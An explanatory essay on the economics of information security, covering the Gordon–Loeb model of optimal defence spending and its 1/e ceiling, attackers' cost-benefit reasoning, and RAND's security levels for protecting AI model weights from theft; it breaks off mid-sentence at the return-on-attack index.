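# The Economics of Attack and Defence in Information Security, and the Theft of AI Model Weights

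## Why security spending is an economic question

Security economics is the study of how costs and incentives shape the protection of information. Researchers work out how much an organisation should spend on defence, when an attack is worth its cost to the attacker, and who bears the loss when defence fails. Most of their economic models deal with ordinary companies and with criminals who want money. A few companies now present a harder case because a foreign government might want to steal the weights of their AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

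### Perfect security is not for sale

A computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground is safe from hackers but useless, as Gordon and Loeb (2002) point out in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Information is worth keeping because people use it, and every person or program with access to it gives an attacker a way in. Gordon and Loeb therefore assume that each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that no finite sum reduces the chance to zero.

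That is only an assumption, but there is a good argument for it. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagined an attacker and a defender searching the same large program for flaws. The program has a million bugs, and each would turn up on average once in a billion hours of testing. The attacker has a day job and tests for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has a large staff and the benefit of ten million hours. On those figures the attacker finds about one bug a year and the defender about 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is almost certainly still open. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his own inputs. The corrected figures make his case stronger.)

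Anderson saw two possible solutions. A single fix, such as a new compiler, might remove thousands of bugs at once, or designers might make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. He doubted that software vendors would choose the second, because a small, strict core makes work harder for the outside developers they need to attract.

Every defender accepts some risk, including those who have never thought about how much. Defenders also have to decide whom they are defending against. Security researchers used to reason about an imaginary opponent who could intercept and alter every message. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, recalls that they stopped because defending against such an opponent everywhere costs too much, so defenders have to find out what real attackers do.

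### Threat, vulnerability and loss

Suppose a retailer's managers think there is a 50% chance that someone will try to break into its customer database this year. Gordon and Loeb call this the threat probability (t = 0.5). If the retailer spends nothing more on security, an attempt would succeed 40% of the time, which they call the vulnerability (v = 0.4). A breach would cost $10 million.

Gordon and Loeb multiply the cost of a breach by the threat probability to get the potential loss, L, which here is $5 million. The name is a little misleading, because a retailer that suffers a breach loses $10 million. The expected loss is vL, or 0.4 × $5 million = $2 million. This is the retailer's average loss over many years like this one if it spends nothing more on security.

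Now suppose the retailer can buy extra security in slices of $500,000, with these invented results:

| Extra spending | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Remaining expected loss | Saved by the latest slice | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $2.0 million | – | $2.0 million |
| $0.5 million | 20% | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| $1.0 million | 12% | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
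| $1.5 million | 8% | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | $1.9 million |

The marginal benefit of the next slice is the amount it would save, and its marginal cost is its price. The first slice saves twice its price, but the second saves $400,000 and costs $500,000, so the retailer should stop after the first. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which Gordon and Loeb wrote with Lei Zhou, turns this into a question for managers of whether another $1 million of security would cut the expected loss by more than $1 million.

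One attempt in five would still get through the retailer's system, which means a 10% chance of a breach this year. On these numbers the budget is right, even if an engineer might find that risk alarming, and spending three times as much would leave the retailer worse off on average. The weak point is the second column of the table, because managers seldom know how much a given purchase lowers the chance of a breach. *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that there is no sure way to find out.

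The phrase "on average" contains another assumption, that the retailer in the example is risk-neutral. Its managers care about the expected result and not about how widely results might vary. Gordon and Loeb illustrate this with two investments. One has equal chances of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000, and the other has equal chances of gaining $40,000 or $60,000. Both have an expected gain of $50,000, so a risk-neutral investor has no preference between them.

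This describes a big firm facing a modest loss fairly well, but it poorly describes anyone facing ruin, who would rather pay the average loss for certain than run the risk. Gordon and Loeb therefore cap the size of the losses they consider, and they say they did not intend the model for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses.

### Where the field came from

In the example, the retailer pays for the security and also suffers the breach. Often the party that pays is not the one that suffers, and this was the main point of Anderson's 2001 paper. He argued that information insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to weak technology.

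His leading case was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, and they suffered much less fraud. In the table's terms, a British bank's own potential loss was close to zero, so hardly any security purchase passed the test, however much its customers were losing. Other differences between the four countries' banks may have contributed, but the gap in fraud is hard to explain by technology, which all of them could buy.

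Anderson had puzzled for years over why American banks spent less while bearing more of the liability. By Anderson's own account, the economist Hal Varian suggested the answer after the two met for dinner in May 2000. The answer was moral hazard, the economists' term for people taking less care when somebody else bears the cost.

Anderson's talk in December 2001 drew about 17 listeners. Six months later he and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security (WEIS) at Berkeley, and scattered observations began to look like a discipline. WEIS met for the 25th time in June 2026, again at Berkeley. Its range has widened considerably, and its *Call for Papers* invites work on cyber-insurance, ransomware, defence strategy and geopolitics.

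### What is unusual about model weights

The economics of a customer database do not carry over neatly to an AI model, because weights are expensive to make. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, and in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo noted that the direct cost of training omits the talent and infrastructure behind it, which a thief also gets to skip.

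Running a model is cheap compared with training it. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). At half a cent, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief would need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the developer fixes before training starts. But the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from them.

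Size is the defender's one advantage. The weights of a frontier model, one at or beyond the best of its day, run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than an idea an engineer remembers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models, found those techniques much harder to contain because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak in a short conversation. A developer can keep the weights in a few places and watch them.

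Once a copy of a model's weights is out, the developer cannot get it back or disable it the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. The thief can run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on paying users. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral.

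The potential loss from the theft of a model is hard to estimate. The developer still has the model and can go on selling access to it. Much of the damage depends on who took the copy and what they do with it, and some of it may harm people who have never dealt with the developer.

### Who might try to take them

A developer cannot afford to defend against everything, so it needs some idea of what different attackers can do. Nevo and colleagues sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should withstand. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency may run OC4 operations routinely and an OC5 operation very rarely.

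| Class of operation | Staff and time | Budget, up to | Head start | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
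| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access to sensitive systems | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
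| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus state resources | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

These are rough thresholds along a continuum, but they have lasted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five classes unchanged in 2026 and renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set of levels for techniques.

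The budgets can mislead because each covers a single operation, which a state begins with tools it has already paid for. An analyst might estimate that a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. Nevo and colleagues warn that this figure is a poor guide to the costs of an intelligence service that already owns one and can reuse it at a far lower marginal cost. The best-equipped states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year.

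Better-funded attackers can also use different kinds of attack. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways of getting closer to a set of weights. With the help of experts, they scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic protection. Tricking an employee into giving up a password or other credentials scores 3 even for amateurs. Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1 for the three lower classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A developer that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against an agent on its staff.

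Each higher security level (SL) requires more protective measures. RAND (2024) suggests that a company can reach SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and ordinary commercial security products. SL2 requires applying the industry's best practice everywhere. At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker may already be on its staff, so it restricts how even authorised people can access the weights and protects them with two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, with the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. Nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and RAND expected that doing so would require help from the national security community.

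This scale is more trustworthy at its lower levels than at its upper ones. It is based on interviews with about thirty experts and on examples of past attacks, and nobody has tested it by counting thefts from companies at each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to an OC5 operation. SL5 itself is defined only as a level that could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. A developer aiming for the highest levels would therefore spend the most money with the least certainty about how much protection it was buying.

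The attacker's motive also changes along the scale. A criminal gang will put $1 million into an operation only if it expects to get more than that back, so a defender can hope to raise the cost until the gang goes elsewhere. A government that sets a thousand people to work for years may not be looking for a financial return. Gordon and Loeb's model is still in use. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Maryland Smith Research, September 2026) recommended it to executives facing AI-driven attacks, with budgets generally capped at 37% of expected losses. But a company whose own AI is the target may be guarding the kind of asset that Gordon and Loeb left out in 2002, and it is unclear whether models built around profit-seeking attackers can still guide spending when the attacker is a state.

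## The Gordon–Loeb model of how much to spend on defence

The retailer in the earlier example had a table showing what each $500,000 of security would achieve. Instead of a table, Gordon and Loeb use a formula for how the chance of a breach falls as spending rises. With such a formula, managers can calculate the best budget and see how it changes when the system is weaker or the data more valuable. Most of the dispute about the model is about which formula is right.

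### The assumptions

The defender makes one decision, which is how much extra to spend on security in the coming period. That amount is z. The breach function S(z, v) is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds after the defender has spent z on a system with initial vulnerability v. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

- **A1:** S(z, 0) = 0. A system that no attack could breach stays that way, whatever the firm spends.
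- **A2:** S(0, v) = v. If the firm spends nothing, the vulnerability stays where it was.
- **A3:** Returns diminish and security is never perfect, as before. In calculus terms, for any v between 0 and 1, the first derivative of S in z is negative, the second is positive, both are continuous, and S tends to zero as z grows.

The model's results depend mainly on A3. This assumption implies that even the first dollar improves security, which would be odd for a firm building its defences from nothing. Gordon and Loeb answer that z is added to the security a firm already has. For example, an IT director who gives slightly more time to security will probably prevent something. Gordon and Loeb concede that real purchases come in lumps and treat the smooth curve as an approximation.

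In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a function that satisfies all three assumptions but allows an absurd result, in which a system that started out more vulnerable than another can end up safer after equal spending. Willemson proposed a fourth assumption to exclude such cases, that S always rises with v. Both formulas that Gordon and Loeb used already satisfy it.

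Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the net benefit of the spending is

[v − S(z, v)]L − z.

The best budget, z*, makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

−S_z(z*, v) · L = 1,

where S_z is the change in the chance of a breach per extra dollar. The left side is the expected loss that the last dollar removes, and the right side is the dollar. The retailer used the same stopping rule, with slices of $500,000 instead of $1.

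Some results hold whatever formula is used. The best budget is always below vL, the firm's expected loss without the spending, because security cannot save more than that. The budget rises with L, and it is zero if the first dollar spent reduces the expected loss by a dollar or less.

### A worked example

To get actual budgets, Gordon and Loeb tried two families of breach function. The first is

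S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β,

where α (above 0) and β (at least 1) measure how much protection a dollar buys. If β = 1 and α = 0.00001, spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and spending $200,000 cuts it to a third. The first-order condition gives

z* = [(vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α.

Suppose that v = 0.64 and L = $400,000, so the expected loss is $256,000. Then vβαL is 2.56, its square root is 1.6, and z* is 0.6 divided by 0.00001, or $60,000. That is 23.4% of the expected loss. The chance that an attack succeeds falls from 0.64 to 0.40, and the expected loss falls to $160,000. The firm has paid $60,000 to save $96,000, so it is $36,000 better off.

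The second family is

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1).

Here the spending goes into the exponent. With the same α, each $100,000 multiplies the chance of a breach by v once more, so 0.64 becomes 0.41 after $100,000 and 0.26 after $200,000. A firm that buys this kind of security is in effect adding further barriers, each as leaky as the one it started with. The best budget is

z* = ln(1 / (−αvL ln v)) / (α ln v),

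as long as this is positive. For the same firm it comes to just under $30,000, half the earlier figure, and leaves the chance of a breach at 0.56.

The two formulas diverge further as vulnerability changes. These are the best budgets for α = 0.00001, L = $400,000 and, in the first function, β = 1:

| Vulnerability (v) | Expected loss (vL) | Best budget, first function | Best budget, second function |
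|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.20 | $80,000 | $0 | $15,700 |
| 0.50 | $200,000 | $41,400 | $47,100 |
| 0.64 | $256,000 | $60,000 | $29,800 |
| 0.80 | $320,000 | $78,900 | $0 |
| 0.95 | $380,000 | $94,900 | $0 |

(Gordon and Loeb print $41,421 as the best budget at a vulnerability of 0.52 under the first function. The formula gives that figure at 0.5.)

### When the best budget is zero

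Both columns start at zero because a system that is already fairly safe has little risk left to remove, so the first dollar spent on defence reduces the expected loss by at most a dollar. Under the first function, this happens whenever v is 0.25 or less.

Under the second function, a firm with these numbers should spend nothing once its vulnerability passes about 0.7 (the zeros at the bottom of the last column), even though its expected loss is then larger than ever. This is because adding a second barrier like the first gives little extra protection when each lets most attacks through. At v = 0.8, spending $10,000 lowers the chance of a breach only to 0.78, which cuts the expected loss by about $7,100. Under the first function, the same spending would cut it by about $29,000.

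Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions. Employees, bankers and potential buyers all know about the sale, so the news could leak from many places, and watching everyone would cost more than even mild secrecy is worth. They conclude that managers should sort information into low, middle and high vulnerability and, if the second function describes their situation, concentrate on the middle group. In their view, managers should consider how much the spending would reduce the loss, which may have little to do with how large the loss is.

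That principle is sound, but the advice to give up depends entirely on the formula. At v = 1 the second function stays at 1 however much the firm spends. Gordon and Loeb's third assumption covers only values of v below 1, and Willemson suspects that they excluded v = 1 to accommodate this function. A firm can usually do something about an attack that is certain to succeed today, and often cheaply.

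The later paper *Investing in Cybersecurity* assumes the opposite, that spending reduces risk fastest where the system is weakest, because the easy fixes are still available. In its example, a hypothetical manufacturer has two sets of data worth $100 million each, one with a 60% chance of a breach and the other with an 80% chance. The manufacturer spends $4 million protecting the first set and only $3 million protecting the second. That $3 million cuts the expected loss on the second set from $80 million to $1.25 million, and a fourth million would not pay for itself. So the budget can fall as vulnerability rises either because protection works too badly to be worth buying, which leaves the firm exposed, or because it works so well that the firm needs less of it.

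Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that the best budget never falls as vulnerability rises if an extra dollar always removes at least as many percentage points of risk from a more vulnerable system as from a less vulnerable one. The first function meets this condition, but the second fails it near v = 1.

### Where the 37% comes from

The 2002 paper's best-known result is that the optimal budget never exceeds 1/e (about 36.8%) of the expected loss under either family of functions. Gordon and Loeb proved this for each family separately. In the first, the budget's largest possible share of the expected loss is (β/(β+1))^(β+1), which is 25% for β = 1, 29.6% for β = 2, and approaches 1/e as β grows. In the second, the share reaches 1/e exactly when −αvL ln v = e. They did not know whether the limit held for every function that satisfied their assumptions.

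Lelarge found why these two otherwise unrelated formulas have the same limit. Both are log-convex in z, which means that the logarithm of S, plotted against spending, is a straight line or curves upwards. Each extra dollar therefore removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This is stricter than A3, which only requires the reduction in percentage points to shrink.

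The proof is short. Write s for the chance of a breach at the best budget, S(z*, v).

1. The slope of ln S is S_z/S. At the best budget the first-order condition makes S_z equal to −1/L, so the slope there is −1/(Ls).
2. A log-convex function never dips below a tangent to the graph of its logarithm. Follow the tangent at z* back to zero spending. It rises by z*/(Ls) on the way and arrives at a height of ln s + z*/(Ls). The graph itself starts at ln v, so ln v ≥ ln s + z*/(Ls).
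3. Rearranging gives z* ≤ L · s · ln(v/s).
4. The right side is zero when s = v and shrinks towards zero as s does. It peaks in between, where ln(v/s) = 1, which means s = v/e. Its value there is vL/e.

So z* cannot exceed vL/e. In the worked example, s is 0.40, step 3 gives a ceiling of about $75,200, and step 4 gives one of about $94,200. The actual budget of $60,000 is below both. Lelarge also showed that the result holds even where S has kinks and no derivative.

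A firm that spends the full 37% of its original expected loss on security still has a v/e chance of a breach, so it expects to lose another 37%. Its net gain is the remaining 26%.

Lelarge also gave a reason to expect log-convexity. Suppose a firm can choose among several protections, and each one independently stops some fraction of attacks. The chance of getting past all of them is then the product of the chances of getting past each. A sensible firm first buys the protection that removes the largest percentage of risk for its price, then the next best, and so on. The percentage removed per dollar therefore shrinks as the budget grows. (Strictly, the argument also needs the firm to be able to buy a fraction of a protection.)

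*IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (Baryshnikov, 2012) extended the result to a wide range of breach functions. Lelarge's theorem shows that log-convexity is sufficient for the 37% limit. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes Baryshnikov as having shown that it is necessary, but in general it is not. Under the first function with β = 1, the share never exceeds 25%, so a small dent in the curve could break its log-convexity without ever raising the share above 37%.

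### Breach functions that break the rule

Lelarge's firm places its protections one behind another, but many defenders have to protect several ways in that sit side by side. For example, a building might have ten unlocked doors and a burglar who picks one at random. The expected loss without locks is $1 million, and a lock for each door costs $90,000. Each lock removes a tenth of the original risk and saves $100,000, so the owner should buy all ten and spend $900,000, or 90% of the expected loss. The first lock removes 10% of the risk, the second removes 11% of what is left, and the last removes all of it. Because these percentages grow, log-convexity fails and the 37% limit no longer applies.

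The building strains Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, because its risk falls in a straight line and reaches zero. But a small change to the curve brings it within their rules. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, studied the function

S(z, v) = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and 0 from there on,

where b is the price of complete security. The largest share of the expected loss that a firm should spend is now ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1). With k = 3 it is 44.4%: a firm that expects to lose $900,000, and could buy complete security for $1.2 million, should spend $400,000. As k falls towards 2 the share approaches 50%.

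A3 does not allow complete security at any price, but Willemson easily adapted the curve to comply. The best budget in the extreme case is b/k, well below b, so one can replace the curve somewhere beyond b/k with a tail that keeps falling but never reaches zero. The best budget stays the same, and the function now satisfies every assumption in the 2002 paper. This settled Gordon and Loeb's open question by showing that their assumptions alone do not imply the 37% limit.

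The 50% ceiling also depends on a technical condition with no obvious meaning for security. Willemson needed k above 2 only because A3 requires the second derivative to be continuous. Without that requirement, k can fall towards 1, the curve approaches the straight line in the ten doors example, and the share approaches 100%.

The Norwegian economist Kjell Hausken had already dropped the assumption of diminishing returns. According to Krutilla and colleagues, he tried concave, linear and logistic functions as well as convex ones, and found that the best budget could exceed the 37% limit and could jump suddenly as vulnerability changed. The logistic version is v / (1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)), where γ and φ are positive constants. If γ is small, early spending barely reduces the risk, further spending reduces it steeply, and then the risk levels off. This would fit the example of the ten doors if the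 burglar tried every handle, because locking only nine of them would then give almost no protection.

Judging each purchase by itself also fails when the curve is logistic. With an expected loss of $1 million, γ = 0.01 and φ = 10 per million dollars, the first $100,000 of spending reduces the expected loss by only about $17,000, so a manager who applied the retailer's test would spend nothing. But the best budget is about $667,000, which cuts the expected loss to about $113,000 and leaves the firm about $220,000 better off.

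Gordon and Loeb accept these counterexamples, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that the rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold. Evidence is therefore needed to show which curve describes real defences, but there is little of it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites work by Hideyuki Tanaka and colleagues in Japan as confirming that spending does not always rise with vulnerability. Willemson criticised a 2005 study by Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura that favoured the second function for viruses spread by email. Tanaka and Matsuura had compared the second function only with the first, and had relied on a ratio that many other functions could also produce.

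Practitioners mostly hear about the percentage. The cybersecurity website ActiveCyber (2026), reporting on a conference that honoured the model's 25 years, summed it up as showing that investment "typically should not exceed ~37% of the expected cyber losses". The word "typically" covers a condition that nobody has checked for most firms. Even where the condition holds, the figure is easy to misuse. It is a ceiling on new spending on top of existing security, not on total spending, and the best budget is often well below it. It is also a share of the expected loss, which for the retailer was $2 million, giving a ceiling of about $736,000. A manager who instead took 37% of the $10 million cost of a breach would get $3.7 million, nearly twice the expected loss.

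### Very large losses

The choice of function matters more as the stakes rise. Under the first function with β = 1, the best budget grows roughly as the square root of the loss, so a loss 100 times larger calls for about ten times the spending. Under the second it grows as the logarithm, and each hundredfold increase in the loss adds the same fixed amount. With v = 0.64 and α = 0.00001 as before:

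| Potential loss (L) | Best budget, first function | Best budget, second function | 37% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $94,000 |
| $40 million | $1.5 million | $1.06 million | $9.4 million |
| $4 billion | $15.9 million | $2.1 million | $942 million |
| $400 billion | $160 million | $3.1 million | $94 billion |

For a potential loss of $4 billion, one formula gives a budget more than seven times the other's, and for $400 billion, about 50 times. The 37% ceiling is far above both formulas' budgets, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

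Under the first function, each tenfold reduction in risk costs the firm about ten times as much as the last, whereas under the second it costs about $516,000 however safe the system already is. Security engineers could reasonably believe the first if they have in mind hunting for the last few flaws in a large program, or the second if they are thinking of adding another layer of encryption.

Experience with small budgets cannot show which function is correct. If α in the second function is adjusted so that both curves give a 43% chance of a breach after $50,000 of spending, they differ by only about one percentage point at $25,000, which no firm could detect in its own records. At $1 million, however, the first function gives a 5.8% chance of a breach and the second gives 0.02%. A company with a great deal to lose has to plan for spending in this higher range, where the curves differ widely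 and data are lacking.

Under Willemson's function, complete security has a price, b, so the budget approaches b as the loss grows but never exceeds it. Whether a given system has such a price therefore matters more than the size of the loss.

### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their model excludes catastrophic losses and national assets, and that it assumes firms are risk-neutral. They expected a more cautious firm to spend more, but did not say how much more, because that depends on how strongly its managers dislike risk.

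They also assumed that extra security has no fixed costs. Suppose the firm in the worked example must first pay $35,000 for an outside audit before any other spending can help. Its total rises to $95,000, or 37.1% of the expected loss, which breaks the 1/e rule even though the first function is log-convex. The firm should still invest, because it gains $1,000. If the audit cost more than $36,000, the firm should spend nothing. Large fixed costs therefore push firms towards either making the full investment or making none.

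The model also covers only one asset, one threat and one decision-maker. Real firms buy protections that cover many systems at once, and a security chief may want a larger budget than the board does. The model leaves out losses that fall on outsiders. There is no simple procedure for estimating t, v or L, and Gordon and Loeb admit that L is especially hard to estimate when the loss would be huge.

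The model also covers only one period, so none of the security a firm buys carries over to the next. Krutilla and colleagues instead treated security as an asset that loses a fraction δ of its value each year and ties up money that could have earned a return of r. They found that the one-period formula is the special case in which δ and r add up to 1, for instance when all the firm's security is worthless after a year and r is zero. When security is more durable, the best level of protection is higher.

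If the $256,000 in the worked example is a yearly loss, security loses 20% of its value each year and r is 5%, the firm should build up protection worth $220,000 and then spend $44,000 a year to maintain it. Its expected yearly loss falls to $80,000. Under the one-period formula, the firm would spend $60,000 every year and still expect to lose $160,000 a year. A budget that looks excessive compared with one year's losses may be sensible if the protection lasts, although new kinds of attack can quickly make old defences obsolete.

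Attacks also tend to come in bursts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, replaced the single, fixed threat with a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The model runs in continuous time, and the chance that an attack causes a breach depends on how vulnerable the system is. Because more attacks may soon follow the first, protection is worth more just after an attack than during a quiet spell.

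Both extensions, like the original model, assume that security affects the outcome of an attack but not the number of attempts. Gordon and Loeb noted in 2002 that real attackers change their strategies in response to new security, and that their model ignored this. A thief who expects to fail may not try at all, and a dollar of security is then worth more than these formulas imply.

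## When an attack pays for the attacker

Gordon and Loeb's defender faces a fixed threat, much as a farmer faces the weather. But a thief can compare the likely takings with the trouble involved and leave a target alone. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the value of the prize to the attacker and C the cost of the attempt. The attacker's net gain is

pG − C,

and an attacker who wants money goes ahead only if this is positive. If there is a chance q of conviction, and the punishment is as bad for the attacker as losing F dollars, the expected penalty qF comes off as well. The economist Gary Becker brought punishment into the theory of crime in this way in 1968.

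Stolen information is often worth much less to the thief than to the victim. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014), a researcher at Microsoft, mentions reports that stolen bank passwords sell for fractions of a penny per dollar. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so the thief needs a "money mule" to accept the transfer and send the money on in a way that no bank can reverse. Each mule can be used for only one or two transactions. Herley therefore includes in C the costs of finding victims, breaking in, and turning access into cash.

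### The deterrence threshold

Suppose the retailer's customer database would fetch a thief $1 million, and an attempt to steal it costs $150,000. The thief breaks even when the chance of success is C/G, or 15%. This is the deterrence threshold, the level of defence at which the attack stops being worth trying. (With a penalty, it is (C + qF)/G.)

The retailer's first $500,000 of extra security lowers the thief's chance of success to 20%. The thief then expects to take $200,000 from an attack that costs $150,000, and so attacks. The second $500,000 lowers the chance to 12%. The thief now expects to take only $120,000, and so does not attack.

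In the earlier table, the second purchase saved $400,000, less than its price. If it keeps the thief away altogether, it saves the whole remaining expected loss of $1 million, and the retailer should buy it. The total budget is then half of the original $2 million expected loss, well over the 37% ceiling. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out this saving because it treats the threat as fixed.

The example makes defence look easier than it is, because it has only one kind of attacker, who knows the odds. Real attackers have different costs and prizes, so their thresholds differ. When defenders make attacks more expensive, the weakest attackers give up first. Jason Healey, co-author of a project to measure whether attackers or defenders are winning on the internet, describes the result as "fewer but fiercer predators" in an email quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) in *Measuring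 the Attack/Defense Balance*.

### Net gain or return on investment

An attacker with several possible targets can rank them by net gain or by return on investment, which is the expected gain divided by the cost. The two rankings can disagree, as in this invented case:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (C) | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 50% | 25% |
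| Prize (G) | $100,000 | $8 million |
| Expected gain (pG) | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Net gain (pG − C) | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Return on investment (pG/C) | 5 | 2 |
| Deterrence threshold (C/G) | 10% | 12.5% |

A gang with $1 million to spend could attack the large firm and expect to clear $1 million. If it can find a hundred small firms, it can attack them all for the same money and expect to clear $4 million. A gang that is short of money should choose targets by their return on the money spent, at least while there are enough small targets to use up its budget. If it is short of skilled hackers instead, it should choose them by the gain per hour of staff time.

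An attacker with ample resources attacks every target that offers a positive net gain, including the large firm. The firm's security chief may be right that criminals get a better return elsewhere, but that protects the firm only from attackers with limited resources. To deter the rest, the firm must lower the chance of success to 12.5% or raise the cost of an attempt to $2 million.

### One break-in method, many victims

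So far we have assumed that each attempt must cover its own cost. But thousands of organisations run the same software, and a thief who finds a flaw in it can use the same exploit (a working method of taking advantage of a flaw) on one victim after another. In 2003 Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what such an exploit is worth to a thief outside the victim organisations.

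Their "serial thief" robs one victim at a time. Each theft brings in pG − qF on average. It also carries a chance d that someone notices how the thief got in and the software's maker fixes the flaw, which ends the spree. Otherwise the thief is back at the start, with an exploit as valuable as before. Its value E is therefore

E = (pG − qF) + (1 − d)E, which gives E = (pG − qF) / d.

Suppose each theft has a 50% chance of yielding $100,000, a 1% chance of a conviction as bad for the thief as losing $1 million, and a 10% chance of exposing the exploit. One theft is worth $40,000 on average, and the exploit is worth $400,000 because it can be expected to last for ten thefts. If the flaw costs $200,000 to find, a thief who plans only one theft would lose money, but a serial thief can expect to make back twice that amount. A company can therefore be worth attacking even if breaking into its software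 costs more than its own data are worth.

The formula also shows two ways defenders can stop the thief. If the chance of exposure doubles to 20%, the exploit's value halves to $200,000, and finding the flaw no longer pays. If instead the chance of success halves to 25%, the value falls even more, to $150,000, because the expected takings halve while the expected penalty stays the same.

No single victim controls the chance that a thief is exposed, because each one benefits from what earlier victims noticed and reported. Schechter and Smith argue that sharing such information also protects the organisation that shares it. A thief who expects one victim to raise the alarm will attack that victim last, and the spree may end before then. They cite a study of household burglary in which homes with signs that the owners would report a break-in were burgled less often. This is only a correlation,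 and a burglar can see such signs more easily than a hacker can tell whether a company would report an attack.

A "parallel thief" instead automates the attack and hits many victims at once, before anyone can issue a fix. If any one victim detects the attack, the thief may lose everything. If every target holds the same loot and adds the same risk r of losing everything, a thief who attacks n targets expects n(1 − nr) times the loot from one. This is largest when n is about 1/(2r). At a risk of 1% per target, the thief does best by attacking about 50 targets, with an even chance of losing everything and an expected gain of 25 times the loot from one. At 2%, the best number is 25 targets, and the expected gain is half as large. The added risk is very small when all the targets use the same defensive product, since an attack that gets past one copy will get past the rest. Schechter and Smith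 therefore favour varied and customised defences.

Dinei Florêncio, also of Microsoft, and Herley objected in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that this model restrains thieves only through the risk of getting caught. They considered that risk negligible for most internet crime and thought that costs held attackers back instead. The objection is half right, because Schechter and Smith do compare an exploit's value with the cost of finding the flaw, but they assume that each further victim costs the thief nothing. In the example above, a cost of $40,000 per victim would make the exploit worthless even if the thief had found it for free.

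Reuse matters less to an attacker who wants something that only one organisation has. Schechter and Smith put business competitors in this group and expected them to look for weaknesses specific to the target, such as badly configured systems or a careless organisation, because such attackers don't need to spread the cost over many victims. A thief who wants one developer's model weights is in the same position.

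### Return-on-attack

Security vendors often justify a product by its return to the buyer, which is the loss it prevents, minus its price, divided by its price. Cremonini and Martini, in *Evaluating Information Security Investments from Attackers Perspective*, proposed in 2005 that buyers should also look at what the product does to the attacker's return. Their return-on-attack index is

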